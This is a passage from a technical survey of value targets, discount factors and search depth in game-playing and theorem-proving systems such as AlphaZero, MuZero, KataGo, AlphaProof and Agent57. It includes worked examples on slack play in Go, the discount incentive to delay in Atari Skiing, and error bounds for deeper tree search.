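With γ = 1, A and B tie, and C is worse than both. With γ = 0.997, A is best, so the discounted player wins quickly. But if A is not available, the discounted player prefers C to B, giving up a certain win for a quick win with a one-in-five risk of a draw. It would still prefer C if the chance of the quick win were only 59%. A player using the undiscounted target never makes this trade, but it also has no reason to choose A over B.

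When several moves win, the search does not favour the fastest. Wu notes that when all moves have the same value, the pUCT rule spreads its simulations roughly in proportion to the priors. In a won position, the program therefore tends to play whichever winning move the policy network already favoured, and training then teaches the network to copy those visit counts. Rules that can turn a win into a draw provide some incentive to finish the game. For example, chess's fifty-move rule allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

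Mistakes in self-play also create some preference for faster wins. If the winning side had a 0.1% chance of spoiling the win on each of its moves, it would win 99% of the time from a position 10 moves from mate and 90% of the time from one 100 moves away. The network would learn this difference and favour the shorter path. This preference weakens as the program makes fewer mistakes.

In Go, training on the final result leads to slack play that gives away points. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that programs of the AlphaGo family choose suboptimal moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin. It adds that they play badly in handicap games, where one side starts with extra stones, because the probability of winning is not very informative there. Silver and colleagues describe a self-play game from AlphaGo Zero's 70th hour of training that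 ended in a win by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Two equal players can also produce a half-point win by playing well, so the margin alone is not evidence of slack play.

In chess, slackness appears as a failure to turn an advantage into a win. An earlier version of Braun's program left the late part of very long games out of training and searched those positions less. It then often failed to convert its advantages before the limit on game length. At the worst point, 27–32% of games reached the limit. These games had no result, so 36–38% of the training positions took their labels from a shallow search near the cut-off. The unreliable labels weakened the endgame play further, which left still more games unfinished. The undiscounted target was only part of the cause, since the network also lacked endgame examples. The program recovered after Braun restored those examples, ran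 a full search at the cut-off and changed several other settings at about the same time.

### Objectives that reward the margin or the speed

The SAI paper explains that training a Go program to maximise its expected score difference would remove the slackness but weaken its play. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. Another wins by 40.5 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5. The average margins are 0.4 and 4.8 points, so a program that maximised the margin would choose the move that usually loses. SAI instead maximises the probability of winning after adding or subtracting imaginary points, which keeps the game close enough that good moves still change that probability. The paper tested the idea on a 7×7 board.

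KataGo adds a small term for the score to the value that its search maximises:

utility = (+1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final score difference, x₀ is the difference the network predicts at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. The constant c was 0.5 at first and 0.4 later. The arctan curve is steepest around x₀ and flattens far from it, so the term never adds or subtracts more than c. When the predicted lead is 20 points on a 19×19 board, securing five more still adds about 0.08, as much as raising the chance of winning by four percentage points. In the two-move example, with x₀ = 0, the safe move has a value of about 0.81 and the gamble about −0.40.

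Wu introduced the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. It rewards a larger margin, not an earlier end to the game. The tests that removed KataGo's components one at a time did not vary this term, so they do not show how it affects playing strength.

Braun's chess program discounts instead. Its search multiplies values by 0.99 for every move by either player, and its training multiplies the game's result by 0.998 for every move that remains. Under the training discount alone, the certain wins of moves A and B would have labels of 0.965 and 0.673. Braun introduced both discounts to make the program convert won positions faster but did not show that either helped. Discounting also makes the value ambiguous, because a label of 0.673 could mean a distant certain win or a near but uncertain one.

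Predicting the remaining length of the game separately avoids this confusion. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, has an extra output that predicts how many moves remain. Its search can use this prediction to add a small, capped bonus for shorter games when it is winning and for longer ones when it is losing. Braun's network also learns to predict the remaining length, but only as an additional training task. The program drops that output before play, so the prediction cannot break ties between a fast win and a slow one.

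### AlphaProof's cost per step

AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, uses an AlphaZero-style search but a different value target. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the system. AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Its actions are tactics, short commands that transform what remains to be proved. An attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

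Each tactic has a reward of −1, and finishing the proof brings no separate reward. The return is the sum of these rewards, so a 10-tactic proof returns −10 and a 100-tactic proof returns −100. This per-step penalty makes AlphaProof favor short solutions, which AlphaZero does not do. Because the sum has no discount, a tactic 200 steps away lowers the return by as much as the next one.

When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals that all need a proof, AlphaProof uses the lowest return among them, so the value of a position is minus the number of tactics in the longest branch. If a tactic leaves one subgoal that needs six more tactics and another that needs two, the return is −1 − 6 = −7, whereas adding up both branches would give −9. A split into two subgoals of four tactics each returns −5, although it also leaves eight tactics in total. Hubert and colleagues chose this definition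 to encourage the program to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

The preference is for fewer tactics, regardless of their length or readability. The paper's supplement includes AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof has two tactics, and the second gives an automatic solver a dense list of hints. A single example cannot show that the reward caused this style, but the reward does favor one complicated tactic over several simple ones.

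The search may also apply a discount. Hubert and colleagues list a "UCB value discount" of 0.99 among its settings (UCB is the family of selection rules that includes pUCT). The name suggests that the search converts a predicted number of tactics T into a score of 0.99^T. A goal ten tactics from completion would then score 0.90, and one a hundred tactics away would score 0.37.

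## MuZero's value target in Atari: observed rewards, an estimate and a discount

AlphaZero sets a position's value target only after the game has ended. An Atari episode can last 27,000 decisions, so MuZero sends its play to the training job in sequences of 200 decisions. In a long episode, most of these sequences stop well before the episode ends. MuZero's value target therefore adds the rewards from the next few decisions to an estimate of the later rewards.

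### Ten observed rewards and a search value

Schrittwieser and colleagues define the target for a position as

z = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν₁₀

Here u₁ to u₁₀ are the rewards MuZero received over the next ten decisions, the bootstrap length n is 10, and the discount γ is 0.997. The last term contains ν₁₀, the search value of the position ten decisions later, which is the average score at the root of the search MuZero ran there during play.

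Suppose MuZero scores 10 points on the third decision and 50 on the eighth, and the search value after the tenth is 400. After discounting, the target is 9.9 + 49.0 + 388.2, or about 447.

A variant named MuZero Reanalyze learns from 200 million frames per game instead of 20 billion, so it has to reuse old play. It shortens n to 5 and takes the estimate from a recent copy of the value network instead of a stored search value. It also trains on each position about twice, while standard MuZero uses one position in ten, and it reduces the weight of the value loss to a quarter to avoid overfitting.

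The board-game target is the same formula with γ = 1 and n extending to the end of the game. Every reward before the last move is 0, and there is no value to estimate after it, so the sum equals the final result.

### Why ten steps is not the horizon

If a game gives one point per decision forever, its discounted return with γ = 0.997 is 333.3. The ten observed rewards contribute 9.9 of this, and the estimate contributes 323.5, or 97%. With n = 5, the estimate's share rises to 98.5%.

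When ν₁₀ equals the discounted return from the tenth decision onwards, z equals the full discounted return. Here n cancels out, as the search depth did in the leaf-value formula. The discounted return is the fixed point of training for any n, because the targets stop changing once the network predicts it.

Training also moves wrong values towards the fixed point. With n = 10, if every estimate is 100 points too low, the targets are 97 points too low. Once the network has fully fitted those targets, the next ones are 94 points too low. The error halves about every 23 such rounds of fitting. With n = 1, halving would take 231 rounds.

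n determines how quickly information about a distant reward travels back. When MuZero first meets a new reward, only the ten positions before it get labels that contain it. In the next round, the estimates at those positions have risen, which raises the labels of the ten positions before them. A reward 1,000 decisions away takes about 100 rounds to reach the current position with n = 10, 200 rounds with n = 5 and 1,000 with n = 1. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021) describes the same one-step-at-a-time spread in Q-learning, which learns a value for each action and needs no search. The spread is somewhat faster in MuZero because the search already extends a few steps past the tenth decision and the network applies what it learns to similar positions.

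A large n also has drawbacks. The observed rewards come from a single stretch of play, so they are affected by luck and exploratory mistakes, and from an older version of the program, which may have played worse than the current one. A small n reduces both problems but relies more on an estimate that may be wrong.

The age of the data matters most when a program has little data. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduces EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns each game from about two hours of play. Its value target uses five observed rewards (n = 5) for new data and one fewer for every 30,000 training steps since the program collected the data, with a minimum of one. EfficientZero also gets the estimate from a new search with the current network.

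Removing both changes lowered the mean score over 26 games from 1.94 to 1.48, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. In a smaller test, removing only the shortening hurt scores more than removing only the new search in five of eight games. These scores vary a lot between sets of runs. In Asterix, the complete program scored 25,558 in one set and 6,219 in another.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) replaces the shortening with a "mixed value target", which, according to the paper, gives more accurate values on old data.

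### The discount in game time

Because n drops out, γ sets the limit on how much a distant reward can count. MuZero makes 15 decisions per second of play, which gives these weights for γ = 0.997:

| Delay in decisions | Playing time | Weight of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 seconds | 97% |
| 100 | 7 seconds | 74% |
| 231 | 15 seconds | 50% |
| 333 | 22 seconds | 37% |
| 1,000 | 67 seconds | 5% |
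| 2,300 | 2.6 minutes | 0.1% |
| 27,000 | 30 minutes | 6 × 10⁻³⁶ |

The weight of a reward therefore halves with every 15 seconds of delay. A million points at the end of the longest possible episode would add about 6 × 10⁻³⁰ points to the value of the opening position. The published scores, however, are undiscounted totals, so MuZero trains for a different objective from the one researchers use to evaluate it.

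Schrittwieser and colleagues took the discount of 0.997, along with a transformation of the values, from R2D2, an earlier DeepMind program that plays Atari without a search. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) lists both among R2D2's settings.

MuZero discounts rewards partly because training is harder without a discount. *Never Give Up* (2020), which describes another DeepMind Atari program, uses its highest discount factor for the policy that plays for score. The stated aim is to get as close as possible to the undiscounted return, but the factor is still only 0.997.

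### Differences too small to learn

The network must also be able to detect the difference that a distant reward makes. With γ = 0.997, ten points that arrive after 200 decisions are worth 5.483 points now. An action that delays them by one decision reduces this value by 0.016 points, or 0.3%, while an action that loses them altogether reduces it by the full 5.483. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the reduction from losing the reward to 9.8 points but shrinks the reduction from a one-decision delay to 0.001.

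Even losing a whole reward can change a position's value very little. In a game that gives 10 points per decision, a typical position has a value of about 3,300. Losing one 10-point reward 700 decisions from now lowers that value by 1.2 points, or 0.04%, which a network whose value estimates are off by 1% cannot reliably detect.

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues study this problem in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015). The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best, and an estimation error larger than the gap can lead a system to choose the worse action. They argue that this matters most for systems that act many times per second, since each action then changes little. Their example is a simulated bicycle that must reach a goal one kilometre away. It takes an action every hundredth of a second, and a successful ride takes at least 50,000 actions.

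The values were stored on a coarse grid. With the standard update rule, the bicycle circled the goal forever under the early policies. With a rule that lowers the values of inferior actions and leaves the best action's value alone, it soon reached the goal. Both rules have the same best policy when the values are exact, so the difference came from how well each tolerates errors.

A high discount factor can also make training unstable. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, explain that as γ approaches 1, neighbouring positions without rewards have almost equal values, so the network tends to treat them alike. When training raises the value of one position, it also raises the value of the next, which is part of the target, so the target rises too. In the worst case the values grow without limit. Pohlen and colleagues added a penalty for changing the next position's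 value, which allowed them to train with γ = 0.999.

### Three ways MuZero handles the size of values

**The value transform.** A network has trouble learning targets on scales as different as those of Atari scores. Many earlier programs clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which changes the goal of the game. Pohlen and colleagues point out that a clipped program playing Bowling cannot distinguish knocking down one pin from knocking down ten. They kept the real rewards and compressed the values instead, and MuZero does the same with the function

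h(x) = sign(x) · (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

The function h turns 10 points into 2.3, 1,000 into 31.6 and 10,000 into 109. MuZero trains the network to predict h(z) and converts the prediction back before the search uses it.

The transform keeps large rewards large, so a distant reward of 10,000 points can still outweigh a small immediate one, which it could not do after clipping. But the transform also shrinks small differences between large values. An extra 10 points raises the output by 2.3 if the value was 0, by 0.17 if it was 1,000 and by 0.06 if it was 10,000.

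The transform also lowers the estimated value of an uncertain reward. Suppose the same position leads to 1,000 points half the time and to nothing otherwise. The average return is 500, but the network learns the average of h(1,000) and h(0), which is 15.8 and converts back to 273 points. MuZero's search would therefore favour a certain 300 points over the gamble. The transform raises the estimated value of an uncertain loss, so an even chance of losing 1,000 points is estimated as a loss of 273 rather than 500.

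Pohlen and colleagues prove that the transform leaves the best policy unchanged when the game is deterministic. The Atari simulator is deterministic, but during training MuZero picks its actions at random in proportion to the visit counts, so the returns still vary. This effect is likely to matter more for distant rewards, because more random choices come before them. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) points out that compressing values and discounting them both change the quantity that the network learns, so either may lead to different behaviour from maximising the undiscounted score.

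In Atari, MuZero's value head assigns a probability to each of the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300. Its prediction is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A transformed target of 3.7 becomes a probability of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. Schrittwieser and colleagues found training on these probabilities more stable than training on the squared error.

The range caps the value at about 58,700, since h turns that number into 300. This cap should rarely matter, because even MuZero's highest score, 1.67 million in Atlantis, would give each position a value of about 20,700 if spread evenly over the longest episode. The network can represent any number between the 601 points, so precision depends on how accurately it learns the probabilities, not on the spacing of the points.

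MuZero rescales the values in its search tree to between 0 and 1. When the values are close together, this magnifies their differences, so a 0.3% loss from delay can determine which action is chosen. It magnifies errors by the same factor. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* gives the example of a tree whose values all lie between 0 and 0.0001. Two actions worth 0.00001 and 0.00005 become 0.1 and 0.5, a large difference that may be only noise. EfficientZero therefore never divides by less than 0.01 when rescaling, which turns the two values into 0.001 and 0.005. Standard MuZero has no such minimum.

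When one value is very different from the rest, rescaling brings the others close together. If one line of play has a value of 0 and two others are worth 1,000 and 1,003, the two good lines become 0.997 and 1. The bonus from the policy network's priors is usually much larger than that difference, so the search mostly follows the priors until it has visited both lines many times.

### Skiing: a discount that rewards delay

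MuZero did badly at the Atari game Skiing. The player must ski downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty. MuZero scored −29,968, far worse than random play at −17,098. A human player scored −4,337, and the best possible score is −3,272.

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, attribute the difficulty to long-term credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a later reward. They write that the reward comes only at the end of the run. In Wang and Ueda's more detailed account, the player loses a little at every step for the time taken and receives the gate penalties together at the finish. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) also describes the gate penalties as coming together at the end.

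Wang and Ueda explain how a low discount factor makes this worse. The penalties arrive at the finish, so a program can reduce their weight by finishing later. It then learns to ski slowly, which puts the finish further from the early gates and requires an even higher discount factor to connect the two.

The size of this incentive follows from the scores, which appear to count hundredths of a second: a near-optimal run takes about 500 decisions, or 33 seconds, and scores about −3,300. One decision therefore costs about 6.7 points of time, and a missed gate costs 500. Suppose that the skier is about to finish with penalties of P points. Waiting one more decision costs 6.7 points but reduces the present cost of the penalties by a fraction 1 − γ. Waiting is better whenever

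(1 − γ) · P > 6.7

With γ = 0.997, delaying improves the discounted return once the penalty P exceeds about 2,200 points, which takes five missed gates. The comparison is the same at the next decision, so the return keeps improving for as long as the skier delays.

Random play takes about 1,300 decisions, or 87 seconds, so about 8,400 points of its score must be penalties for roughly 17 missed gates. A program that begins near random play and trains with γ = 0.997 therefore misses far more gates than the number at which slowing down starts to raise its discounted return. Wang and Ueda report that a run lasts about 4,500 decisions when the player slows down a lot. That is 300 seconds, or 30,000 points, almost exactly MuZero's score. In a run that long, a gate missed at the start lowers the value of the opening position by less than a thousandth of a point.

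With γ = 0.9998, waiting would pay only after 67 missed gates. The results with higher discount factors fit this explanation:

| Player | Discount factor | Score in Skiing |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 0.997 | −30,022 |
| MuZero | 0.997 | −29,968 |
| Random play | – | −17,098 |
| R2D2, modified | 0.9999 | −4,596 |
| Human | – | −4,337 |
| Agent57 | chosen during training, 0.99 to 0.9999 | −4,203 |
| R2D2, modified | chosen during training | −3,851 |

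Agent57, which does not use search, learns 32 policies at once, each with its own discount factor and degree of exploration. A separate controller tries the policies and then favors those that earn the highest undiscounted scores. In Skiing, the controller soon settled on a high discount factor. Agent57 still needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute this to the greater variance of returns over such long horizons. They also say that R2D2 with a fixed discount factor of 0.9999 beats the human score, but its mean score was slightly lower than the human one, a difference well within the spread between runs.

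The modified R2D2 used a different training loss as well as a different discount factor. A version with the new loss, the usual discount and longer training sequences scored −10,784, so some of the improvement probably came from the loss and the longer sequences. It still scored far below the versions with higher discount factors.

Wang and Ueda scored higher than Agent57 using γ of about 0.9998 and less than 0.1% of Agent57's computation. Their best single result was around −3,350. They caution that the comparison is unfair because they tuned the discount to this game. Their program has no search and bootstraps after a single reward, so MuZero did not need deeper search or a larger n to do better here.

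*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* avoids the discount in another way. It trains a network to split each reward into contributions from earlier positions, then gives the program each contribution as an artificial reward as soon as it reaches such a position. The program can therefore be penalized immediately for missing a gate, even 500 decisions before the finish. In Skiing, the program learned from these artificial rewards alone.

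### Montezuma's Revenge: a reward never found

MuZero also scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of climbing and jumping through rooms, where a human scored 4,753. The usual explanation here is the difficulty of exploration. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list it among the games in which a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first positive reward. If MuZero never collects that reward, all ten observed rewards in every target are 0. The value estimates then have a fixed point of 0 in every state, whatever γ is, and the search has no basis for favouring one action over another.

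Raising the discount factor helped much less than in Skiing. R2D2 with γ = 0.9999 scored 1,665, with large differences between runs. Agent57 scored 9,352. Like *Never Give Up*, on which it builds, it adds an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it can learn before it scores its first points.

The discount still matters once a program has found the rewards. Pohlen and colleagues use Montezuma's Revenge as an example of long delays, since its rewards can be several hundred steps apart. A reward 300 decisions away keeps 41% of its weight with γ = 0.997 but only 5% with γ = 0.99. Their program was the first of its kind to complete the game's first level. It used a discount factor of 0.999 and recordings of an expert human player, and the recordings largely solved the exploration problem.

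Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues group Solaris, a space game, with Skiing. MuZero scored 57 on Solaris, against 1,236 for random play. R2D2's main improvement on the game came from training its recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, on sequences of 160 steps instead of 80. With the longer sequences and its usual discount factor, R2D2 scored 52,501. With γ = 0.9999 it scored 14,815, and results varied very widely between runs. A higher discount factor therefore does not help in every game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that using 0.9999 for every game made R2D2 very unstable, so they let Agent57 choose the factor game by game.

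### Discount factors and bootstrap lengths in other programs

Programs that play Atari differ widely in both settings:

| Program | γ per decision | Discount horizon | Observed rewards before the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pohlen and colleagues | 0.999 | 67 seconds | 1 and 10 |
| MuZero | 0.997 | 22 seconds | 10 |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 0.997 | 22 seconds | 5 |
| Agent57 | 0.99 to 0.9999 | 7 seconds to 11 minutes | no fixed number |
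| Wang and Ueda, in Skiing | 0.9998 | 5.6 minutes | 1 |
| EfficientZero | 0.988 | 5.6 seconds | 1 to 5 |

Agent57 uses Retrace, which has no fixed n. Retrace adds corrections from later steps but reduces their weight by at least 5% per step, and by more where the current policy would be unlikely to repeat the stored action. This reduces the influence of old data more gradually than EfficientZero's rule of dropping whole rewards.

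EfficientZero's table of settings gives a discount of 0.997⁴, or about 0.988. The exponent matches the four frames that each decision lasts, so the program appears to apply 0.997 per frame, whereas MuZero applies it per decision. EfficientZero's horizon is therefore 84 decisions, compared with 333 for MuZero. It would favor 10 points later over 1 point now for a delay of up to 191 decisions, compared with 766 for MuZero. EfficientZero thus gives considerably less weight to distant rewards, although both programs use the same kind of search with 50 simulations. It still scored above human level on average.

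EfficientZero further shortens its horizon by treating the loss of a life as the end of the episode during training, so the value of a position includes no rewards from later lives. The program learns to avoid losing a life, but it cannot learn that an action in one life will lead to rewards in the next. Agent57 does not cut off the return when a life is lost.

AlphaProof, a theorem prover from 2025, does not discount its return. Braun's 2026 chess program discounts the game's result by 0.998 per move, so in its average game of about 104 moves, the result keeps 81% of its weight at the opening position. MuZero's discount reduces an Atari reward to 81% of its weight in less than five seconds of play.

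## What deeper search adds

Deeper search helps only when the leaf values contain errors, because it reduces the effect of those errors on the choice of move. By comparing moves several steps ahead, it can find that a move with a high prior loses or that one with a low prior wins.

### Search as policy improvement

*Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison exact with the h-greedy policy, where h is the search depth D. The policy scores every plan of D actions by its D rewards plus the discounted value of the position it reaches, takes the first action of the best plan, and plans again from the next position. With D = 1, it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next value.

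Efroni and colleagues prove that when the leaf values are the exact values of some policy, the D-step greedy policy is at least as good as that policy in every state, and better in some state unless the old policy was already optimal. A training loop can repeat this by computing the new policy's exact values and searching again. Each round shrinks the largest remaining gap to the optimal values to at most γ^D times its previous size. A larger D therefore needs fewer rounds, and an unlimited D needs only one, but each round takes more computation. Efroni and colleagues describe the tree search in AlphaGo Zero as an approximate version of this procedure.

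MCTS has leaves at many depths instead of one. Efroni and colleagues also analyse a policy that mixes all depths, in which each extra step gets κ times the weight of the one before. With κ = 0.8, the average depth is five steps. At γ = 0.997, the mixture multiplies the gap by 0.9852 per round, compared with 0.9851 for a fixed depth of five, so the spread of depths matters little in this analysis.

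The guarantee of improvement requires exact values. A search that starts from an arbitrary value estimate has no such guarantee (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

### How much a leaf error can cost

If the search tries every plan of D actions with a perfect model, and every leaf value is within ε of the position's true value under optimal play, we can bound the return lost to these errors in four steps.

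1. One step above the leaves, a position's value is the largest of the sums r + γv over its actions. Each sum is off by at most γε, so the largest is also off by at most γε.
2. Every further step towards the root multiplies the error by γ again. The score of each action at the root is therefore off by at most γ^D·ε.
3. The search may overrate one action by that amount and underrate the best action by the same amount. A single choice can therefore lose at most 2γ^D·ε.
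4. The program makes such a choice at every step, and the discount reduces the weight of later losses. The total loss is at most 2γ^D·ε · (1 + γ + γ² + …), which is

loss ≤ 2γ^D·ε / (1−γ)

For D = 1 this is a standard result, and *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) states it as a lemma. The argument also works for two-player games, because the minimum of several estimates is off by no more than the largest error among them.

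With γ = 0.997, the limit is 665ε for a one-step search, 657ε for five steps and 574ε for fifty. Fifty steps of perfect search reduce it by only 14% compared with one step, and halving it takes 231 steps. The limit is very loose because it assumes the most harmful error at every decision. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 333 points, so the limit is informative only when ε is below about half a point. If the network overrates every position by 100 points, ε is 100, but the choices do not change.

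Depth matters more when errors pass from one round of training to the next. In a follow-up paper, Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the eventual loss of a training loop that adds an error of up to ε to the values in every round:

loss ≤ (2γ^D·ε + δ) / ((1−γ)(1−γ^D))

Here δ is the largest amount by which the search's plan can fall short of the best D-step plan. With γ = 0.997 and δ = 0, the limit is about 222,000ε for one step, 44,000ε for five and 4,100ε for fifty. These multiples are too large to predict the actual loss, but they fall 54-fold between one step and fifty because the search in each round shrinks the errors carried over from the previous round. In a test on a small grid with random errors of up to 0.3 in the values, deeper search brought the final policy closer to the best one.

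Neither formula is informative when γ = 1, as in chess and Go, because 1/(1−γ) is then infinite and γ^D is 1 at every depth, so the search does not shrink a leaf error. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) fills part of this gap with a result for undiscounted tasks of H steps, in which a program computes values backwards from the end in jumps of h steps. If each jump adds an error of at most ε, an h-step search loses at most (2H/h)·ε. For a task of 80 steps, that is 160ε with one-step search and 20ε with eight-step search. Here too, deeper search helps because errors can accumulate fewer times.

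MCTS meets the assumptions only loosely. It does not try every plan, and it scores a move by the average value of the leaves below it, which includes weak continuations until the visits concentrate on the strong ones. It also relies on the policy network to choose what to examine. In MuZero, an untried action starts with an average of 0 on the search's scale from 0 to 1. If its prior is 0.001, its bonus is still below 0.04 after 800 visits to the node, and the search will ignore the action as long as any other has an average above 0.04. A deeper search can therefore still miss an important move. Efroni and colleagues' term δ covers such omissions, and the formula does not multiply it by γ^D.

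### Where the gain from depth comes from

The bounds assume the same ε for every leaf. In real games some leaves are much easier to score than others, and a deeper search can reach them.

Deeper search helps most clearly when it reaches rewards or finished games, which replace the value network's estimates. If it reaches neither, and the network gives all the leaves the same value, extra depth adds nothing. Junyent, Jonsson and Gómez (2019), in *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains*, tested AlphaZero in small mazes where the player must fetch a key and then reach a door to earn a reward of 1. AlphaZero did worse than their own method, which stops following a line once it produces nothing new and so reaches distant states sooner. They suggest that MCTS explores such mazes poorly because it ignores how the states are structured.

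Search can also reach a position that is easier to judge. Suppose White's rook, conventionally worth five points, captures a bishop worth three that a pawn protects. White is three points up after the capture, two points down after the pawn recaptures, and one point down after another white piece takes the pawn. Counting pieces is reliable only when the exchange is over. Chess programs therefore often use quiescence search, which plays out exchanges and threats before scoring a position. *Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control* (Bertsekas, 2022) lists AlphaZero among these programs, but the search that Silver and colleagues published has no such stage and has to find the recaptures through ordinary simulations.

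One strong reply is enough to refute a move, but showing that a move is good requires an answer to every reply. If each side has 35 moves, a program that examines all 35 replies to the best move and finds a refutation of each of the other 34 moves on the first try needs to search only 69 of the 1,225 possible lines. Conventional chess programs save work this way with alpha-beta pruning. In AlphaZero, the policy network's priors have a similar effect because they direct the first simulations to likely replies.

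### A capture that loses to one reply

In a chess position with White to move, White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and pawns on b2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on e8 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. Material is equal, and White's rook can capture the pawn on a7.

Suppose White can capture a pawn or play the quiet move h3. The value network gives +0.30 after the capture, because White is then a pawn ahead, and +0.05 after h3, so a one-step search chooses the capture.

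A two-step search also examines Black's replies. After the capture, Black can checkmate by moving the rook to e1, because White's pawns block the king's escape and the rook that guarded the first rank has gone to a7. The search therefore replaces +0.30 with the true result, −1. After h3, White's rook still guards e1 and the king has a free square on h2. The score for h3 stays near +0.05, so the search chooses it.

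MCTS reaches the same choice more gradually. Suppose the first four simulations through the capture each return +0.30 because they try other replies, and every later one reaches the checkmate. The average after the fifth simulation is +0.04, which is below the score for h3, and after the twentieth it is −0.74. A well-trained network would probably predict this checkmate without any search, but the same correction works when the refutation is several moves longer and the network doesn't predict it.

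### Bertsekas's account: one step of Newton's method

Dimitri Bertsekas, a control theorist, explains the strength of AlphaZero's search using Newton's method, an idea from numerical analysis. In Bellman's equation, the value of a position equals the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next position. Newton's method solves an equation by starting from a guess, replacing the curve with its tangent there, and solving the resulting linear equation exactly.

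*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) describes a one-step search as one step of Newton's method on Bellman's equation, starting from the leaf values. Fixing the policy that the search produces removes the choice between actions, which makes the equation linear. This linear equation gives the tangent at the leaf values, and its solution is the policy's true performance. Near a solution, each Newton step roughly squares the error, so the method converges very fast. A D-step search first improves the starting point with D−1 ordinary updates, each of which replaces a position's value with its best one-step score, and then takes the Newton step.

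Bertsekas illustrates this with a controller that must keep a number x close to zero. In the simplest version, the controller adds u to x at each step, at a cost of x² + u². The lowest possible total cost from x is 1.618x². The table shows the controller's actual total cost, as a multiple of x², when its search uses Kx² as the leaf estimate.

| Leaf estimate K | One-step search | Two-step search | Three-step search |
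|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.667 | 1.619 | 1.618 |
| 0 | unlimited | 1.667 | 1.619 |

A value estimate that is 85% too high makes the one-step controller only 3% worse. With an estimate of zero, the one-step controller calculates no benefit from moving x, so it leaves x where it is and incurs a penalty of x² at every step. Searching one step deeper largely fixes this.

Bertsekas concludes that the Newton step mainly determines how well the program plays, with training secondary. The evidence for this ranking in games is thin. AlphaZero with search is far stronger than its policy network alone, but that would be expected under any account of search as policy improvement. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) objects that a single Newton step is enough only from a good starting point, that there seems to be no general rule for choosing one, and that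 the support for the approach is mainly experimental. Rawat adds that the Newton view does not account for how MCTS selects which lines to examine, and that extra depth works through the ordinary updates rather than through further Newton steps.

Those updates are much more powerful in the controller example than in Atari. Near the solution, each one removes about 85% of the remaining error in K, while a step of search with γ = 0.997 is only guaranteed to remove 0.3% of a leaf error. The Newton step solves the equation for whatever discount the program uses, so it could not have fixed MuZero's play in Skiing, where delaying the finish improved the discounted return.

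### When deeper search makes play worse

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, added search to Atari programs trained without it. The programs were trained copies of Rainbow, which estimates a value for each action. The search tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth and used the Atari emulator as its model, so it predicted future states and rewards exactly. Scores fell in many games, sometimes to the level of random play, and they fell especially sharply with a depth of one.

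The one-step search chose badly because its leaf values, the estimates for the screens one move ahead, were unreliable. In an example from Breakout, a ball is falling and the paddle should move left. Rainbow's values for the current screen correctly favoured left. But Rainbow had rarely moved any other way in such situations, so its values for the screens that follow the other moves were unreliable and too high. The one-step search compared those values and moved right. It agreed with Rainbow's own choice in only 18% of states in Breakout and about 2% in the game Frostbite.

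Deeper search can overestimate values because it picks the highest of many uncertain estimates. If four leaves all have a true value of 0 and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.0 on average. With 16 leaves it is about 1.8. Deeper trees have more leaves, and the search tends to choose unfamiliar branches because their estimates have the largest errors. Hallak and colleagues subtracted a penalty for this effect from every branch that starts with an action the trained program would not have chosen. Game scores then rose steadily with depth and more than doubled in several games, which is strong evidence that errors in the value estimates had made deeper search harmful.

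AlphaZero and MuZero have some protection against errors in their value networks. They train these networks on games played with search, so the positions that the search favors also appear in the training data. They also average leaf scores instead of taking the highest. The policy network's priors steer simulations away from unfamiliar moves, which can make the search miss a good move but also keeps it away from positions that the value network cannot evaluate accurately.

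An inaccurate model is another source of harm. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the one-step bound to a model whose rewards and transition probabilities are off by at most α:

loss ≤ 2(γε + α + γα·(V_max − V_min)/2) / (1−γ)

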